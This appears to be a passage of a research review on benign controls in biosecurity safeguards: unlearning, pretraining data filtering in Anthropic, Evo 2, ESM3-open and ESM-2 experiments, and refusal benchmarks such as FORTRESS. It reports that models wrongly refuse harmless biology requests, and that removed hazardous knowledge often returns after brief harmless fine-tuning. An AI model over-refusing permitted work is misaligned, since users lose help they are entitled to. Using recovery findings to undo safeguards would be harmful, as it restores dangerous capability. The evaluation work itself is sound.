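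The WAGLE results are closest to what a developer wants, since much of the target knowledge did not return after harmless training. But most of the damage to the retain set also remained. In the last row, the model was still 12 points below its original score on material it was supposed to keep, so lasting removal may also cause lasting collateral damage. Xu, Yue and colleagues call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because the further training was brief and training on other data might have recovered more.

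They also found a way to predict recovery without further training. For each layer, they measured how far the model's activations had moved along the two directions in which the original activations varied most, then averaged the distances over the layers. On the retain set, the average was about 121 after aggressive gradient ascent and 9 after the moderate version. Further training reduced these to about 95 and 1. If a control score has collapsed but the activations have barely moved, the knowledge is therefore probably suppressed rather than lost. The thresholds depend on the model and method, so a developer couldn't assume these numbers apply to another model.

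The most direct comparison for hazardous biology is in the August 2026 forum post, where the writer trained the six models on school mathematics problems. A version that had been close to guessing on everything rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP-Bio and from 24.9% to 54.7% on MMLU. The post correctly treats the parallel rise as a reason not to count the WMDP-Bio gain as specific recovery. The rise on MMLU, the control, also shows that the removal had suppressed benign knowledge along with the hazardous kind, because mathematics problems don't teach law or medicine.

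The RMU version's WMDP-Bio score, by contrast, rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score slipped from 62.5% to 59.2%. RMU had barely lowered the MMLU score, so there was little to recover, and the average can't show what happened to virology. No published study appears to report benign virology scores at all three stages: before hazardous biology was removed, after it was removed, and after harmless training. Li and colleagues' version of Zephyr would be the obvious model to test because it did so badly on virology.

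Suppressed benign knowledge still counts as collateral damage, because users can't get the answers they need from the model. A developer can restore it with little new training, but in most of these experiments the hazardous knowledge came back as well. Lost knowledge has to be taught again, and the developer can choose which parts to teach. If users can reach a model only through an interface and can't retrain it, a developer might reasonably accept suppression of hazardous knowledge.

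### Multiple choice and laboratory work

Restoring a model's multiple-choice score would not show that it was useful to biologists again. Biologists ask for explanations, help with a failed experiment, or comments on a plan, and rarely ask multiple-choice questions. Removal studies in 2026 still rely mostly on such questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for instance, measures both hazardous and retained knowledge by accuracy on question sets.

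Rathi and Radford also scored open-ended answers. They asked their largest models commonly searched health questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. As a control, they used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with the medical ones removed. They chose it because its wording resembles that of the health questions. Word-level filtering made correct health answers about ten times less frequent according to the paper's main text, or up to 20 times according to a figure caption. Performance on Alpaca did not drop much.

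This control matches the format well, but it tests general helpfulness, not biology. The researchers wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, and tested it with MMLU questions and the loss on research papers. Word-level filtering slightly lowered the MMLU biology score and had no effect on less related subjects. It is unknown whether the models also became worse at explaining biology in their own words.

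Studies of hazardous biology have also scored some open answers, such as answers to Ko and colleagues' keyword questions. But no published removal study in biology appears to use protocol troubleshooting or realistic research tasks as a benign control, so there is no direct evidence on whether a model that keeps its college biology score can still help someone in a laboratory.

The tests themselves exist, but two 2025 papers use them to measure a model's capabilities, not to check what knowledge survived a removal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three short-answer questions that introduced a mistake and described the failed result. The questions depend more on hands-on experience than on published facts, and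 12 other experts took the test to provide a human baseline. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), uses TroubleshootingBench alongside 70 open questions that graders mark against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should include.

Newer tests stay closer to everyday research. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) builds its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. *K-Bench* (2026) uses the whole range of requests that scientists send to an AI agent. *K-Bench* notes that both tests give up a clean answer key for realism. Without a clean key, scoring is more expensive and the grader's errors are added to the model's.

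Using such tests as controls would raise similar problems to the earlier ones. TroubleshootingBench draws on virology as well as genetics and protein engineering, so experts would have to decide which protocols were benign. With 156 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points, and three questions on the same protocol aren't independent. The difficulty of the questions may be a bigger obstacle. Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and if a model that small can't troubleshoot an experiment before unlearning, its score has no room to fall.

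A developer could start with simpler open questions about harmless laboratory work that the untreated model usually answers well. Graders could mark correctness and coherence separately, and record unanswered questions as unanswered rather than wrong. Asking each question again with a relevant passage in the prompt would help show whether a poor answer came from missing facts or from interference.

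## Benign controls in developers' assessments and in biological sequence models

Companies that filter training data, testers who check what chatbots refuse, and biologists who train models on DNA or proteins all compare a model's score on hazardous material with its score on harmless material. Filtering experiments, like unlearning research, mostly measure what a model knows. Refusal tests measure whether a model answers or refuses, and tests of sequence models measure how well those models predict biological sequences.

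### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples.

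Chen and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP questions. The benign controls were MMLU questions on chemistry and biology, MMLU as a whole, prose, computer code and mathematics. They included the chemistry and biology questions because these subjects are close to the filtered material, so a filter that removed too much would probably harm performance on them. When a filter did remove too much, the harm was mainly in chemistry and biology. This is evidence from a commercial developer for scoring nearby subjects separately.

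For multiple-choice tests, they report the share of the above-chance score that the filtered model keeps, which is the r of the specificity formula. At the threshold they chose, the hazard score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so

r = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The post describes this 2.9-point fall as a 33% reduction, which sounds larger. Each accuracy has a published uncertainty of 0.4 points, which makes r uncertain by about 0.06. The filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed more of the hazardous knowledge, and their unfiltered models had more of it. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with good knowledge of the subject.

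Chen and colleagues report no significant drop on any of the benign controls, although the mathematics results were noisy. They show the changes only in plots, as ratios to the unfiltered model's scores, and don't give the underlying accuracies, so it is hard to tell how large a drop the test could have detected. If the unfiltered model scored 35% on chemistry and biology, for example, losing a third of its above-chance knowledge would lower the score by only 3.3 points. Chemistry and biology also share a single score, so a loss in biology alone would be diluted.

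The researchers used that score to choose among three filters, then reported the chosen filter's results on the same questions. Choosing by a noisy score favours a filter that scored well by chance, so the true damage may be somewhat larger than reported. A second set of benign biology questions, held back for the final test, would have avoided this problem.

An earlier step in the experiment shows how a benign control can mislead. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were its answers to MMLU science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version trained only to be helpful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, given written instructions about what to flag, was the best classifier on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96. A classifier scores 1 if it catches every harmful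 document and flags no harmless ones. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

The ranking did not hold on real training data. When the researchers added the instructed classifier as a second step after the small one, the resulting model's hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. A filter can therefore separate synthetic examples of hazardous and harmless science almost perfectly and still do poorly on web documents.

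Anthropic's post is unusually detailed for a company. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In the same article, Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, says companies have the resources for this kind of research but reveal little about how they train their models. Knowing that a filter exists does not help outsiders judge how much harmless biology it removed.

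### Paired requests and wrongful refusals

Tests of refusal include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses both to distinguish a model that has become better at refusing harmful requests from one that just refuses more often.

FORTRESS, a test from Scale AI, pairs each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts with a benign counterpart. The prompts cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which adapts the test to South Korea, describes the benign prompts as sharing keywords or a topic with the harmful ones but having a clearly innocent purpose. For instance, if a harmful prompt concerned a dangerous infection, its counterpart might ask why hospitals isolate patients who have it, and a model that refused both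 would probably be reacting to the name of the disease.

The benign prompts don't fully match the harmful ones. The harmful prompts use tactics such as role play, obfuscation and emotional appeals to get around a model's safeguards. If the benign ones are plain questions, a model could pass by refusing anything that looks like role play, and the test would not show whether it can tell harmful biology questions from harmless ones when both are plainly worded.

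*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* takes its harmful prompts from FORTRESS and one other set, and its benign prompts from five collections. One of these, OR-Bench-Hard, contains safe prompts that are likely to trigger a refusal. Using several collections covers more kinds of wrongful refusal, but the harmful and benign prompts no longer match in subject.

According to its technical report, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), the company Writer's Palmyra x6 model scored 96.4 out of 100 on the benign twins in FORTRESS when it had its usual system message, the standing instructions that Writer's service adds automatically. On the harmful prompts it scored 67.0 for safety, compared with 58.4 for the base model. The benign score implies that the model wrongly refused about 18 of the 500 twins, but it doesn't show how many of those were about biology. BioTIER is better suited to finding out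 which biology questions a model refuses, because all its harmless prompts are about biology.

The two Palmyra scores also measure different things. A judge model graded each response to a harmful prompt on about seven yes-or-no criteria, so a response can be partly unsafe. The benign score measures how rarely the model refused benign prompts. A reader therefore can't combine the two into the refusal selectivity used in *Mark, Don't Erase*, which requires refusal rates for both harmful and benign prompts.

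A refusal test also can't replace a test of benign knowledge, because it doesn't check whether a model's answers are right. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a benign prompt counts against a model only if the model refuses it. A confident but false explanation of how vaccines work would therefore count as a success, as would any attempted answer from an unlearned model that had lost introductory virology.

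Refusal tests can also mislead about how a safeguard will work in practice, because they contain about as many harmful requests as harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 biology conversations are harmful, and that a classifier stops 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would look excellent on a balanced test, but in use it would stop about 100 harmless conversations for every nine harmful ones.

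Real conversations are also less clear-cut than test prompts. When Anthropic used a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, some of those it flagged were harmless discussions of current events, which became clear only when another tool reviewed several flagged conversations together. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data do not capture well. The same is likely in biology, where an outbreak in the news would prompt many harmless questions about a dangerous virus.

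### Viral sequences in Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Biological sequence models learn from strings of DNA letters, or of the amino acids that make up proteins, much as language models learn from text. Researchers use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new sequences. These models can't answer exam questions, and most can't refuse requests. To limit misuse, some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data, then compare the model's performance on viral and non-viral sequences.

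Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is a DNA model whose largest version has 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they trained it on sequences from all domains of life but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

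The researchers checked the exclusion in several ways. Evo 2 had higher perplexity, meaning it predicted sequences less well, on viruses from a US government list of dangerous pathogens than on non-pathogenic viruses or viruses of bacteria and similar microbes. Its predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, but on bacterial and human proteins it was competitive with the best comparable protein models. When the researchers prompted it to complete viral proteins, the results were effectively random.

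These results are what one would expect if the exclusion had worked, but Evo 2 might have done worse on dangerous viruses anyway. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. Finding out would require training a second Evo 2 on unfiltered data, which would be very expensive.

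EvolutionaryScale did train such a twin for ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. The company removed viral proteins from ESM3-open's training data, along with proteins from other organisms and toxins on the US list, 10.6 million sequences in total. It also removed keywords related to viruses and toxins so that users could not use them as prompts. The twin was trained with the same amount of computation but without these precautions.

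| Test | Unfiltered twin | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows are rank correlations between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements. The third is a measure of structural accuracy, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

ESM3-open's scores for viral and other proteins are 0.28 apart. Its unfiltered twin also did worse on viral proteins, with a gap of 0.18, so nearly two-thirds of ESM3-open's gap has nothing to do with the filter. Without the twin, the whole gap might look like an effect of filtering. Evo 2's comparisons between kinds of sequence could have the same problem, but Evo 2 has no twin with which to measure it.

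The estimate of how much knowledge the filter removed also depends on which score is treated as equivalent to guessing. If that baseline is zero correlation, ESM3-open kept 61% of the twin's score on viral mutations. But BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, also scores about 0.17 without any information about particular protein families. If BLOSUM's score is the baseline instead, the filter removed essentially everything the twin had learned about how mutations affect these viral families.

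The filter had much less effect on the model's predictions of viral protein structure, where accuracy fell by only 0.04. Some of what a model learns about folding from other proteins presumably also applies to viral ones. A developer who tested only structure would therefore conclude that the filter had done little, while one who tested only mutations would conclude that it had worked very well.

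In later tests of Evo 2, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used plasmids, small DNA molecules found mostly in bacteria, as its harmless baseline. Evo 2's training data had included plasmids. After a little further training, the model's perplexity on a viral species it had not been trained on fell to about its perplexity on plasmids. This shows that the exclusion was not durable, but it doesn't show that the model had regained everything it would have learned from unfiltered data, because plasmids and viruses may not be equally predictable. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the same research, adds that in some cases the excluded knowledge had never fully disappeared.

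### Protein models trained with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and their co-authors, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, ran the experiment missing from the Evo 2 work, on a smaller scale and with proteins. They trained ESM-2-type models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on unfiltered data with models trained on filtered data for the same number of steps. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

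Maiwald and colleagues used three tests, each with a viral and a non-viral part:

- filling in hidden amino acids, on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins
- predicting the effects of mutations, on 31 viral and 186 non-viral sets of laboratory measurements
- predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, on viral and non-viral proteins that they had matched for length and assembly

In the first test, the widest filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability. The loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, which is a change in probability of less than 1%.

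Maiwald and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which most studies of benign controls do not. This test shows whether the data rule out a change larger than a given margin, in this case 0.02. They did, which is positive evidence that the filter spared non-viral proteins. A finding of "no significant drop" would have been weaker evidence, because it can mean either that the control held steady or that the test was too small to detect a change. An equivalence test would have made Anthropic's experiment more informative about benign chemistry and biology.

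The clearest result for mutations comes from comparing small and large models. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. A filtered model's correlation rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (error range 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

In the third test, which used matched proteins, filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it on non-viral proteins by 0.6 points. The gain may have come from the extra training on non-viral proteins that replaced training on viral ones.

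Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. Rathi and Radford found the same when they filtered out medical text. Their largest filtered language model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. In both studies, the gap grew because unfiltered models improved faster with size. A test on a small model may therefore understate how much a filter will reduce a large model's abilities.

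The average over all viruses hides a great deal, just as the average over all of MMLU does. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation for mutations fell by an average of 0.124 across the 31 viral data sets. Six of these were on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and their average fall was 0.342. They account for

(6 × 0.342) ÷ (31 × 0.124) ≈ 0.53

or just over half of the total. On nine data sets for the influenza family, the fall was only 0.018. Retroviruses also accounted for most of the damage in the first test, probably because the unfiltered model had predicted them best and so had the most to lose. In general, filtering did more damage in that test to families that the unfiltered model had predicted well.

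The experiment also used other virus families as a benign control very close to the target. When the researchers removed only some viruses, the 650-million-parameter model became worse at predicting those families but stayed about as good at predicting the others. Apparent exceptions were mostly families with few test sequences. In this kind of model, one group of viruses can therefore be removed while largely sparing its neighbours, whereas RMU could not spare introductory virology in a language model. Part of the reason may be that a protein model learns each family mainly from that family's own sequences, while a textbook explains many viruses with the same few ideas.

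The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't say how much results vary between training runs. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, and other designs might respond differently to filtering. The scores measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and no established test converts them into a level of danger. Further training restored the lost performance at modest cost, though it slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, by more than the original filtering had.

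### What each comparison holds constant

These comparisons can control for other differences between models by pairing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and for differences in test material by using similar hazard and control items.

| Setting | Held constant | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filtering | Number of training examples, through an unfiltered twin; multiple-choice format for WMDP and MMLU | Subject, difficulty and how common the facts are |
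| FORTRESS pairs | Keywords or topic | Purpose of the request, possibly its style, and the method of scoring |
| Evo 2 | The model and the type of prediction | Type of organism, and how predictable its sequences are |
| ESM3-open | Computation, through an unfiltered twin; the type of prediction | Type of organism, and how well the twin predicted it |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Training steps, through unfiltered twins; the type of prediction; in one test, protein length and assembly | Type of organism, and how well the twin predicted it |

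None of these comparisons matches the hazard and control for difficulty. An unfiltered twin solves part of that problem, because a gap that existed before filtering shows up in both models. But a score that starts close to its floor still has little room to fall.

Sequence data is easier to label because databases record which organism a protein comes from, so researchers can separate viral from non-viral sequences without asking experts to judge each one. But viral proteins are not necessarily dangerous. Viruses that infect only bacteria are harmless to people, and some could be used to treat infections. A filter that removes every viral protein removes theirs too. Vaccine researchers also need good predictions about human viruses. When all viral proteins are labelled hazardous, worse predictions for any of this work count as a success, much as lost knowledge of introductory virology does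 when a developer leaves virology out of the benign control. Evo 2's developers kept viruses of bacteria in the training data, so researchers could score at least one group of harmless viruses separately.
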